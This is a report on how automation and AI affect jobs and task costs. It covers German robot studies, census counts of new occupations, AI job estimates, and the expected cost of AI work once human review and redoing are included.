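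In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied Germany from 1994 to 2014, using a design close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's. In an earlier version, they estimated a loss of about two manufacturing jobs per robot, or some 275,000 in total, but new service jobs made up for it. Workers already in the factories mostly kept their jobs, often by taking on new tasks at the same plant, while young people found fewer openings.

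In the American telephone exchanges, by contrast, experienced women lost the most and the next generation adjusted. This is probably because AT&T's machines eliminated most of an occupation at once, while German plants could retrain workers and hire fewer beginners. German workers also had strong unions and works councils to bargain for them. Who loses from automation may therefore depend as much on how employers cut jobs as on what the machines do.

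### Why firms that automate often grow

Companies that buy robots usually end up with more workers. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 for *Robots and Firms* (2021). Those that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and employment by about 10 per cent, while firms that did not adopt them lost a substantial number of jobs. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo, studied 55,390 French firms. Only 598 of them adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these were large firms with a fifth of manufacturing employment. They expanded while their competitors shrank, and total employment fell in the industries that adopted more robots.

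For example, two factories might each employ 100 people and make 1,000 chairs. One buys robots that cut the labour needed per chair by 40 per cent, and it lowers its price. Its sales rise to 1,800 chairs, so it needs 108 workers. The other factory's sales fall to 300 chairs, so it needs only 30. Total sales rise by 5 per cent, but the industry loses 62 of its 200 jobs.

A study of the first factory alone would find a gain of eight jobs. Comparing it with its rival would be even more misleading, because the rival lost its customers as a result of the robots and no longer shows what would have happened without them. Acemoglu and Restrepo's regional measure avoids this problem because it is based on an area's industries. It assigns the same exposure to towns with either factory and so captures the combined loss.

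Firms that buy robots are often already doing well, so some of their growth would have happened anyway. Two studies address this by using government policies that made equipment cheaper for some firms than for others. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Mark Curtis and colleagues, 2021) examines an American tax break that let manufacturers deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Plants in the industries that benefited most bought more equipment and hired more production workers, but neither wages nor productivity rose. The tax break covered all kinds of machinery, much of which helps workers do their jobs without replacing them.

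*New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, by Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri, compares Finnish manufacturers that won technology subsidies with similar applicants that did not. Employment at the winning firms rose by roughly 20 per cent relative to the others, and their mix of skills barely changed. Most used the new machines to make new types of product or serve new customers, and few used them to make the same things with fewer people. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that new technology widens the range of work, though some of the new orders may have come at other firms' expense.

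Autor and colleagues cite both studies as exceptions to the usual finding that new technology lowers workers' share of income. The exceptions make sense if firms can buy machines without automating tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise found job losses from robots but not from computers or capital investment in general.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines from the 1970s onwards, but the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. In his 2015 book *Learning by Doing*, Bessen argues that this was because cash machines made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, and banks opened 43 per cent more urban branches. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and accounts.

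Multiplying those two changes gives about 7 per cent fewer urban tellers, so the new branches nearly made up for the lost jobs. The causes are also hard to separate. Banks could open more branches partly because states and then Congress relaxed limits on where they could operate, which might have happened without cash machines. Cash machines spread everywhere over the same decades, so Bessen had no pair of places like Lowell and Lawrence to compare. The case is best treated as an illustration of how lower costs can keep people in work.

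The growth did not last, and by 2023 the United States had about 350,000 tellers, over a third fewer than in 2010. Customers had begun to bank by phone and computer, and banks closed branches. A cash machine takes over one of a teller's tasks, but a banking app removes most reasons to visit a branch. The recovery in the first decades was therefore a poor guide to the effect of the next technology.

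### What happened to costs

These studies measure jobs far better than costs. None gives the full cost of connecting a call or welding a car body before and after automation. In telephones, customers took over the dialling and often paid more, although calls were slightly quicker. AT&T wanted to stop its costs rising as cities grew, so bills could go up after the changeover even if automatic service cost less than manual service would have. There is better evidence of lower prices for robots, from Graetz and Michaels's comparison of countries.

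Robots also cost much more to use than to buy. Acemoglu and Restrepo report average prices of about $44,000 to $88,000 depending on the industry, but about two-thirds of the total cost of using robots goes to specialist firms that install, program and maintain them. Robots create this new work directly, but in Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures there was too little of it to offset the job losses nearby.

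The value of output grew faster in American industries that adopted more robots, while labour's share of that value fell. Cheaper production and more output thus coincided with less work for people, at least locally.

Language models will be harder to study this way. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people in Lawrence and Lowell could use it on the same day. Researchers can still compare occupations, or firms that adopted AI early and late. But firms choose when to adopt it, and those that move first may already have been growing.

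## Job titles and job advertisements: counting new kinds of work

In the 1900 US census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant. In 1910 they wrote "Inventor, aeroplane". The Census Bureau did not add "airplane designer" to its list of occupations until the 1950 edition, when enough other people were reporting that kind of work. Economists who study whether technology creates new kinds of work rely heavily on this list because it covers the whole country and is usable back to 1930. It includes new occupations that employment totals hide, but sometimes decades late.

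### How a title gets onto the list

People answering the US census describe their jobs in their own words. Census Bureau coders look up each answer in an index of about 30,000 titles, grouped into several hundred broader occupations. When several answers match nothing in the index, the coders tell their managers, who decide whether the work is distinct and common enough for its own entry. The Bureau added "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000, "sommelier" in 2010 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. America had sommeliers long before 2010, but too few to list separately from other restaurant staff. A new title can therefore mean that an existing job has become more common rather than that a new kind of work has appeared.

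The Bureau does not mark which entries are new, and it often rewords old ones. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018, first by computer and then by hand, and discarded titles that only renamed existing work. They did not count "software applications developer", for example, because the index already had "software developer". They kept titles that added a specialism, a tool or method, or a required qualification. As a check, they looked up the titles in digitised books and found that the typical one entered the index around the time its use in books peaked.

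The Bureau seldom removes titles from the index, because someone may still report an old one, so researchers cannot use the index to measure which kinds of work have died out.

### From titles to numbers of workers

Public census files give each person's broad occupation but not their exact job title. To estimate how many people do new work, the economist Jeffrey Lin proposed in 2011 using the share of titles in each occupation that are new. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, he assumed that 5 per cent of its workers do new work. Autor and colleagues used this method to estimate that roughly 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau added after 1940. The estimate was 74 per cent for professionals and 46 per cent for production workers.

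The 60 per cent figure is probably too high, because the method assumes that a title has as many workers in its first year as one that has existed for a century. For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues matched each confidential written answer in the Bureau's American Community Survey from 2011 to 2023 to the closest title in the index. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers had titles introduced since 1970, whereas Lin's method gives about one in three. Their figure may be a little low, because they counted weak matches to new titles as old work.

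In the 1950 census, 7.2 per cent of workers had job titles introduced since 1930. That is 3.6 per cent per decade, compared with about 3.8 per cent per decade since 1970. New work therefore seems to have spread about as fast in the computer age as in the middle of the twentieth century, though the comparison is rough because people do not move into new titles at a steady rate.

The kind of new work changed more than the amount. In 1950 more than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs, which paid mid-level wages. In the recent data more than four in ten are professionals or managers. Among people with less than four years of college, new work has shifted towards health and personal services, which usually pay less than the earlier factory and office jobs.

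Technology also directly accounts for less of the new work since 1970 than one might expect. Autor and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sort the new titles by whether a technology had plausibly given rise to them, as with "wind turbine erector" but not "conference planner". Human checkers agreed with 95 per cent of its labels in a sample. GPT-4o linked a little over half of the new titles to a technology, but only a third of the people in new work held one of those titles, down from 46 per cent in 1950. Most of the others had jobs that arose from higher incomes, an ageing population or changing tastes. Technology may have contributed to some of those jobs indirectly by helping to raise incomes.

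### Which inventions lead to new work

A technology can create jobs or take them over, but a list of job titles shows only the jobs it creates. To capture both, Autor and colleagues (2024) classified inventions using the text of every US invention patent from 1920 to 2018. They compared each patent with each occupation's census titles, which indicate what the occupation produces, and with a government dictionary's description of the tasks its workers do. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled the occupation's products and as automating it if it resembled the tasks. They kept the closest 15 per cent of matches and gave more weight to patents that later inventors often cited.

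By this method, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmenting beauty workers, and a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor counts as automating the work of mail handlers. Some matches are less convincing. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counts as automating dry cleaners' work, although the coat removes the need for cleaning instead of doing it. A patent can also count as both augmenting and automating. Occupations with many augmenting patents usually have many automating ones too, so the results depend on the occupations where the two counts differ.

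Occupations with 10 per cent more augmenting patents gained about 2 per cent more new titles over a decade. Automating patents made no clear difference once the researchers had controlled for augmenting ones. Demand also mattered. Occupations that faced more competition from Chinese imports after 1990 gained fewer new titles, though they had not been falling behind in the previous 20 years. Occupations whose customers grew in number as the population's age mix changed, such as practical nursing, gained more.

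These results are evidence against the idea that automating a job normally leads to new work in the same occupation, but they do not rule out new work elsewhere. When American cities automated their telephone exchanges, the next generation of young women found jobs as typists and waitresses. A comparison between occupations would not link those jobs to the exchanges.

Autor and colleagues then estimated the effect on employment. Inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing, so the researchers used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict which occupations would see more invention for reasons unrelated to current demand. Over the whole period, 10 per cent more augmenting patents raised an occupation's employment by 0.36 per cent per decade, and 10 per cent more automating patents lowered it by 0.42 per cent. The table splits the results into two periods and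 includes a simpler comparison that does not use the earlier breakthroughs.

| Change in employment per decade from 10% more patents | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Augmenting, simple comparison | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Augmenting, using earlier breakthroughs | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automating, simple comparison | −0.03% | −0.20% |
| Automating, using earlier breakthroughs | −0.28% | −0.51% |

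Automation reduced employment more after 1980 than before, while augmentation added no more than before and probably less. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from quite different data, on industry labour shares, so the pattern is fairly believable but not certain. The simple comparisons differ clearly between the two periods, but the breakthrough estimates for 1940–1980 are so imprecise that they are compatible with no change. Autor and colleagues also warn that their patent measure is too crude to settle the question. The data end in 2018, so they cannot show whether language models will turn out to be automation or augmentation.

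### Who does new work and what it pays

Workers under 30 are the most likely to do new work and those over 55 the least, according to the 2026 paper by Autor and colleagues. Among people in the same occupation, industry and county, someone with an advanced degree is 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than someone who stopped at high school. City dwellers also do more new work. All these patterns appear in the 1950 data too.

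People in new work earn about 17 per cent more than other workers, mostly because new titles are more common in occupations that pay well. Among similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap shrinks to 1.8 per cent. It is 3.9 per cent for titles linked to technology and 1 per cent for the rest. The gap also depends heavily on how recent the title is. The table below compares the pay of people in newer titles in 2011–2023 with that of similar people whose job titles already existed in 1970.

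| When the title was new | All new work | Linked to technology | Other new work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–2018 | +4.8% | +9.6% | +3.1% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% | +4.0% | +0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | about 0 | −1.3% |

Autor and colleagues think that new work pays more because few people can do it at first, and that the advantage fades as others learn. Alternatively, titles from the 2000s may describe jobs that are better and will stay better. The data cannot rule this out, because they compare old and new titles at one time rather than following titles as they age. Autor and colleagues point out that the same pattern appears both in work linked to technology and in other work, which would be an odd coincidence if recent titles just happened to be better. Their explanation seems more likely, though a falling premium could also mean that demand for the skill has dropped. They describe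 the premium for technology-linked work as more durable. It starts higher, but it has also vanished in the oldest group of titles.

The researchers linked the 1940 and 1950 census records of about a third of workers. Of those doing new work in 1940, 19 per cent were doing new work in 1950, compared with 7 per cent of everyone else. The other 81 per cent of the 1940 group had moved to an older kind of job or had described their work differently. People doing new work in 1950 earned a premium of nearly 4 per cent. Separately, people who had done new work in 1940 earned about 1 per cent more in 1950 than similar people who had not. Both gaps remained after the researchers allowed for each person's pay in 1940, which suggests that the gaps arose partly because people learned something valuable in new work, and not only because abler people chose it.

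### New work from wartime factories

During the Second World War the US government paid for large factories in counties that had not been major manufacturing centres. Autor and colleagues used this to test whether demand alone can create new kinds of work, comparing counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not. In 1940 the two groups had the same share of workers in new work. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and the gap was about twice as large within manufacturing. Nearly all of the difference came from job titles linked to technology.

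Much of the gain went to workers who already lived in these counties in 1940. They were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be doing new work ten years later than similar workers elsewhere. These effects are small compared with the national share of 7.2 per cent, but the plants probably caused them, because there was no gap in 1940.

The government bought aircraft and munitions because it was at war, not because they had become cheaper. A surge in spending can evidently create new work without any fall in costs, so new occupations appearing alongside AI would not prove that lower costs created them. This matters in 2026 because much of the hiring that people attribute to AI comes from companies spending heavily to build it.

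### Occupations that AI has created so far

The census index cannot yet show what new kinds of work language models have created, because the latest edition that Autor and colleagues could use dates from 2018. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* treats such delays as a general weakness of official statistics on emerging occupations. Recent counts therefore come mostly from job advertisements and profiles on professional networks.

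*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines AI development jobs as those that need specialist knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems. CSET researchers trained a program to recognise such jobs in American advertisements and found 331,445 of them in 2025. From employee profiles, they estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States did this work in March 2026, less than 1 per cent of employment.

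The definition used can greatly change such a count. An earlier CSET study counted everybody in 54 occupations that did or could take part in developing AI products, and got 14 million workers for 2018, 27 times as many as the narrower count. The narrower count is better evidence of new work, because a broad one includes people who only use AI tools and people whose jobs AI might change.

If 18.3 per cent of workers have titles that appeared between 1970 and 2018, new work has grown by about 0.4 per cent of the workforce a year, or some 600,000 people at today's level of employment. CSET's entire count of AI developers, including those who were in the field before ChatGPT, is smaller than one year of that growth. The comparison is rough and somewhat harsh, since new titles take time to attract workers and the count probably excludes people who label data for AI companies. Even so, the number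 of specialist AI jobs is not yet large by historical standards.

LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) gives a larger figure, 1.3 million new AI jobs between 2023 and 2025, because it counts more kinds of job and covers the whole world. Of these, 774,000 were for data annotators, who label examples for training AI and judge its answers. The others included AI engineers, heads of AI and forward-deployed engineers, who help customers fit AI into their daily operations. Jobs for forward-deployed engineers grew 42-fold, though from a tiny base. The World Economic Forum (2026) and Fortune (2026) also report 1.3 million, but they are quoting LinkedIn, so they add no independent support.

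LinkedIn describes these jobs as highly skilled, but nearly 60 per cent of them are in data annotation. Some annotators are doctors or lawyers who grade expert answers, while others draw boxes around cars in photographs. A count of profiles also does not distinguish full-time work from a few hours a week. The companies that train large models are small employers, though LinkedIn found that their headcount rose 92 per cent in a year, to an average of 2,400.

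The most optimistic figure comes from The Economist, which estimated in September 2026 that the AI boom was associated with about a million new jobs in the United States. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Destroy Jobs* (2026) reports this alongside an estimate of 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023. The two numbers are not a fair comparison, because the layoff estimate omits jobs lost when employers stop hiring because of AI, while the million includes builders and electricians as well as AI specialists. Employment in five industries connected with data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, was about 320,000 above its previous trend.

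The same article cites Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, for the claim that AI-specific roles make up about 1 per cent of professional positions, or a million jobs. These two figures are inconsistent unless there are about 100 million professional jobs, which would be more than 60 per cent of all American employment. Levanon's million is therefore weak support for The Economist's total, although the two numbers match.

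Data centres also provide the clearest figure on pay. Installing and maintaining equipment in them pays about 40 per cent more than comparable work elsewhere, according to the jobs site Indeed. This is far above any premium that Autor and colleagues found, but they compared people of similar education and age in the same county, and Indeed may not have. Data centres create more well-paid work, but few of the jobs would count as new in the census sense. An electrician who wires a data centre is using a trade that existed long before AI and earns more because electricians are scarce. Some of the jobs will also end when construction does.

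### New jobs and new names

The role of AI engineer is more than five years old, although LinkedIn writes that roles such as data annotator and AI engineer did not exist five years ago. The census index has included "artificial intelligence specialist" since 2000, and Outlook Business' *AI Roles Lead LinkedIn’s Fastest-Growing Jobs in 2026* notes that AI engineers, who top LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs, are also called machine learning engineers. Under the rule that excluded "software applications developer", many AI engineers would not count as doing new work.

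LinkedIn's data collection makes such renaming hard to detect. Its list of growing jobs uses changes to members' profiles, including updated information as well as new appointments, according to Social Media Today. Somebody who changes "machine learning engineer" to "AI engineer" to attract recruiters may therefore look like a new hire. LinkedIn reduces the problem by grouping similar titles into about 15,000 occupations and then into about 3,600 jobs, as the OECD's page *LinkedIn data* explains. LinkedIn classes a job as an "AI job" if it requires AI skills, judging partly by how common those skills are among the people who do it. When listing AI skills becomes fashionable, an old job could qualify without much change in the work.

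Company claims need the same caution. PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn’t Exist Before AI* (2026) reports that Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, has said AI created 13 job categories there that did not exist two years earlier. Some of these may be new specialisms, and others may be new names for software and support jobs. The number of categories does not show which are which, or how many people Box employs in them.

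Counting job titles can also miss new work. An accountant who starts checking an AI's drafts keeps the old title, and a count of titles would have missed many of the brief new tasks in the factories of the 1890s. Renaming existing jobs makes the count too high, and no published figure corrects for both errors.

### Whether displaced workers get the new jobs

Even a perfect count of new jobs would not show who fills them. Autor and colleagues found that 93 per cent of workers in older occupations in 1940 were still in older occupations in 1950. New work went disproportionately to young and well-educated people, while the losses from automation since 1980 fell heavily on production and clerical workers. Those who lost such jobs may have found others, but employers generally did not hire them as cybersecurity analysts.

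The wartime counties show that existing residents can move into new work when it arrives near their homes and employers need them badly. The prospects for people displaced by AI look less favourable. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the declining jobs are in the lower-paid two-fifths of the market, many of them in offices and shops, while about 60 per cent of the growing ones are in the better-paid two-fifths. These projections depend on how fast firms adopt AI, but roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs already require a certificate or other credential, so a payroll clerk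 who loses work to AI would have to qualify before wiring data centres.

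## Prices and graded output: what a task costs when AI does it

Wright's agents timed every step in a shoe factory but did not record what its machines cost. The makers of language models publish their prices, which are low but cover only part of what a task costs. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, in November 2026 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. At that rate a letter of 1,000 tokens costs 4 cents to write, the price of about seven seconds of office work at $20 an hour. Somebody still has to read the letter before it goes out, and write a new one if it is no good.

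### The cost of an acceptable result

Suppose a firm pays a person $400 to do a task. It could let AI try first, at $2 an attempt, and pay someone $50 to review the result. If the result is good enough, the firm uses it. Otherwise a person does the whole task for the usual $400. As long as the reviewer catches every failure, the expected cost is:

Expected cost = AI attempt + review + (1 − success rate) × cost of a person doing the task

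| Success rate | Expected cost | Compared with $400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $412 | 3% more |
| 16% | $388 | 3% less |
| 67% | $185 | 54% less |
| 95% | $72 | 82% less |
| 100% | $52 | 87% less |

The AI has to succeed at least 13 per cent of the time to be worth trying, because the attempt and the review cost $52, which is 13 per cent of $400. The AI's price hardly affects this break-even rate. A free attempt would lower it only to 12.5 per cent, whereas a reviewer who cost $150 would raise it to 38 per cent.

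Real reviewers miss some failures. Suppose they miss one in ten, and each one they miss costs the firm $5,000 in refunds and repairs. At a two-thirds success rate, the expected cost then rises from $185 to $339, which eliminates most of the saving.

The firm could also run the AI again after a failure. Whether that helps depends on why it failed. Thompson (2026), the director of the MIT FutureTech research group, points out in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that a success rate of two-thirds may mean that AI does some tasks well every time and others badly every time, or that it does any given task well two times out of three. If failures are random, the firm needs one and a half attempts on average and pays $78 per task. If a third of the tasks are beyond the AI, trying those a second time raises the expected cost per task from $185 to $203. Graded samples usually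 give only the average success rate, so a firm has to find out for itself which case applies.

### Fixed costs

Before language models, the main expense was often building the system. Thompson describes an earlier MIT study of computer vision, software that recognises things in images. The study estimated whether firms would save money by automating about 1,000 visual tasks in roughly 800 American occupations, after paying to build, run and maintain a system for each task. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 per cent of the wages employers paid for these tasks.

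Thompson's example is a bakery that wants a camera to check its ingredients for spoilage. The cost of building such a system hardly depends on how much labour it replaces. If the system costs $100,000 a year, a factory that bakes 70 million loaves pays about a seventh of a cent per loaf. A corner bakery that bakes 70,000 loaves would pay $1.43 per loaf, far more than it could save on labour.

The 23 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest. A firm can start using a general language model without building anything, and many of these models can also read images, so the fixed cost must have fallen for some of the visual tasks too. But somebody still has to connect the model to the firm's files and software, which costs a small firm about as much as a large one.

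### What review leaves of the saving

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar cost formula to realistic office work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks involve producing work such as spreadsheets, slides, legal documents and engineering drawings. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, although they could sometimes recognize the AI's work by its style.

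A person needed an average of 404 minutes for one of these tasks, which comes to $361 at median wages. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, produced its version at 1/474 of that cost. Reviewing the AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. The table converts the study's ratios into dollars. The win rate is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the AI's work, and the last column assumes that a person redoes every task the AI lost.

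| Model | Win rate | One AI attempt | Attempt, review and redoing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 |

The saving thus shrinks from more than 99 per cent to 15 per cent. The firm would have spent less without AI than with GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's attempts were by far the cheapest. GPT-5 cost about 11 times as much per attempt but gave the lowest total cost, because people had less to redo.

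Some of the assumptions understate the saving from AI. Patwardhan and colleagues left out the cost of reviewing the human expert's work, though most firms would review it too. Adding the same $86 review cost to every task that a person does raises the saving with GPT-5 from 15 to about 20 per cent. If the firm keeps asking GPT-5 until it gets an acceptable answer, and each try has the same chance of success, the cost falls to about $222, or 39 per cent less than the cost of using a person.

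The definition of success matters more. A document can lose to one by an expert with 14 years' experience and still be useful. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of professionals to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, the reviewers most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29 per cent of the losses bad or catastrophic. A firm that accepted everything else would redo about 18 per cent of all tasks instead of 61 per cent, and its cost per task would fall to about $151. With the same model, tasks and wages, a firm would therefore save either 15 or 58 per cent, depending on how good it needs the work to be.

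The professionals rated about 3 per cent of the losses, or nearly one task in 50, as catastrophic, for instance because the AI gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. The cost estimates leave out the damage from such errors when a reviewer misses them, which in medicine or law could easily outweigh the saving on all the other tasks.

### How often the output is good enough

GDPval covers a few occupations in depth. The best source for breadth is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Thompson's group at MIT. The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and kept those where a language model could plausibly save at least a tenth of the time. They wrote realistic examples of 6,648 of these tasks, gave each example to five of 41 models, and had people with experience of the work rate the answers from 1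 to 9. A rating of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 means it matches the work of an average worker, and 9 means it is better than that.

Across all models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 per cent scored at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9. The share scoring at least 7 ranged from about 50 per cent for legal tasks to 69 per cent for installation, maintenance and repair. The study covers only tasks with a substantial text component, so the repair category includes work such as writing a mechanic's report but not the repair itself.

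On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, it would reach around 80 per cent by the end of 2026. Mertens and colleagues project 88 to 97 per cent for most of their tasks by 2030, but regard this as a fast scenario because the growth in computing power may slow. In their data, the best models could reach 80 per cent only on tasks that take a person five minutes or less.

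The Remote Labor Index gives a far lower figure. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200 and an average of $633. Trained reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

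When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on six projects, or 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed on about 38 projects, or 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. These results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best score is probably higher now.

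Rates of 70 and 16 per cent are compatible because the two studies test very different tasks. The models in the MIT study wrote at most 700 words from a prompt that contained all the information they needed. The freelance projects require an agent to produce complete sets of files in professional software, and one bad file can make a whole project fail. The standards also differ, since a minimally sufficient memo passes in the MIT study, while a freelance project has to match the professional's.

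The studies also disagree about how much worse AI does on longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times as long lowered AI's success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. In GDPval, AI did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, and studies of software and research tasks by the evaluation group METR show a much steeper fall. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work explains most of the difference, because METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have one right answer. If they are right, firms cannot rely on the time a task takes people as a general guide to whether AI can do it.

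### Whether AI can do the reviewing

Since review makes up so much of the cost, firms would like AI to do that as well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. It adjusted the judge's strictness until the verdicts on older models matched those of people. On newer models, the judge passed far more projects than human reviewers did. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for the reviewers, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent. If a firm had relied on the judge, at least 65 of every 100 GPT-5.5 projects it accepted would not have been good enough.

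One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why this is hard. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A reviewer had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice, and current agents are poor at using such software. This supports the warning by Catalini and colleagues that an AI checker can share the blind spots of the AI it checks. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, though not for deciding what to send to a client.

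### Why bills rise while token prices fall

Fable 5.2 costs considerably less per token than Fable 5.1 did, but a firm's bill is the price per token times the number of tokens, and agents use a great many. If the price halves and a task uses three times as many tokens, the bill rises by 50%.

Part of the increase arises because, at each step, the model reads everything that has happened so far before deciding what to do next. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens per step, then over 100 steps it writes 200,000 tokens, which cost $8 at Fable 5.2's prices, and reads 9.9 million, which cost $79. Over 200 steps, the writing costs twice as much and the reading four times as much, so the total rises from $87 to $334. AI companies give discounts for rereading the same text, but even with a 90 per cent discount, doubling the number of steps would triple the total, from $16 to $48.

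Models also write more before they answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found that Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens over its nine tests, almost four times the median for competing models. It took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). At $40 per million tokens, that money would buy about 660,000 tokens, as much text as several novels. GPT-5's attempts in GDPval cost 76 cents each. The tasks differ, so the gap is not a price rise for the same work, but it does show that one attempt can now cost far more than a few cents.

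The Remote Labor Index shows the same trend. At launch, Scale Labs let agents spend up to $30 per project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Some of the extra money paid for a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work. Dividing the limit by the success rate gives the maximum AI cost per accepted project. The last column adds an assumed $50 for a person to review each attempt.

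| Agent | Spending limit | Accepted projects | AI cost per accepted project, at most | With $50 reviews, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best at launch (Manus) | $30 | 2.5% | $1,200 | $3,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 | $1,600 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 | $1,200 |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 | $1,270 |

The average freelancer charged $633, so a client who gave every project to any one of these agents would probably have lost money. The true costs are lower than the table's because most projects finished below the spending limit. Early successes clustered in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, and a client who gave AI only those kinds of projects would do much better than average. The maximum cost per accepted project, including review, fell by about 60 per cent in less than a year, even though the spending limit for the best agent rose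 fivefold.

Scale Labs publishes its own measure of savings, which counts a failed project as saving nothing. This is too generous, because the client has still paid for the attempt and for someone to check it, so every failure is a loss under the formula above.

At $27 an attempt, AI is also too expensive for many small jobs. No firm would pay that for a task a person does in half an hour for $15. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say that Fable 5.2 already costs too much for many tasks. Their benchmark leaves out industries such as government and real estate to focus on valuable work like chip design and law. Mowshowitz thinks that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5, the next model down in Anthropic's range.

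O'Shei recommends sending tasks to cheaper models first and using the expensive ones only when those fail. Whether this saves money depends on whether a person or software checks the results. Suppose a $2 model succeeds on half of the $400 tasks, and a $27 model succeeds on those and on 60 per cent of the rest. If a person reviews every attempt for $50, starting with the expensive model costs $157 per task, and starting with the cheap one costs about $171, because half of the tasks need a second review. If software can test the results for almost nothing, as it often can with code, starting with the expensive model costs $107 and starting with the cheap one costs about $96. So a firm that relies on human reviewers may save money by using the best model first.

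### Tests on real work

Most graded tasks make AI look better than it would at work, because whoever wrote the task has already done part of the job. GDPval's instructions gave the full context, and its tasks left out work that needs proprietary software or conversations with colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of that context by cutting the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, removing explanations of where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context for itself. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing directly with a client, which for many freelancers is a large part of the job.

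Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to get closer to real conditions by testing models on its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers proposed picking tasks that people do regularly and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. AI failed all the tasks he chose. Epoch then expanded the test to 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

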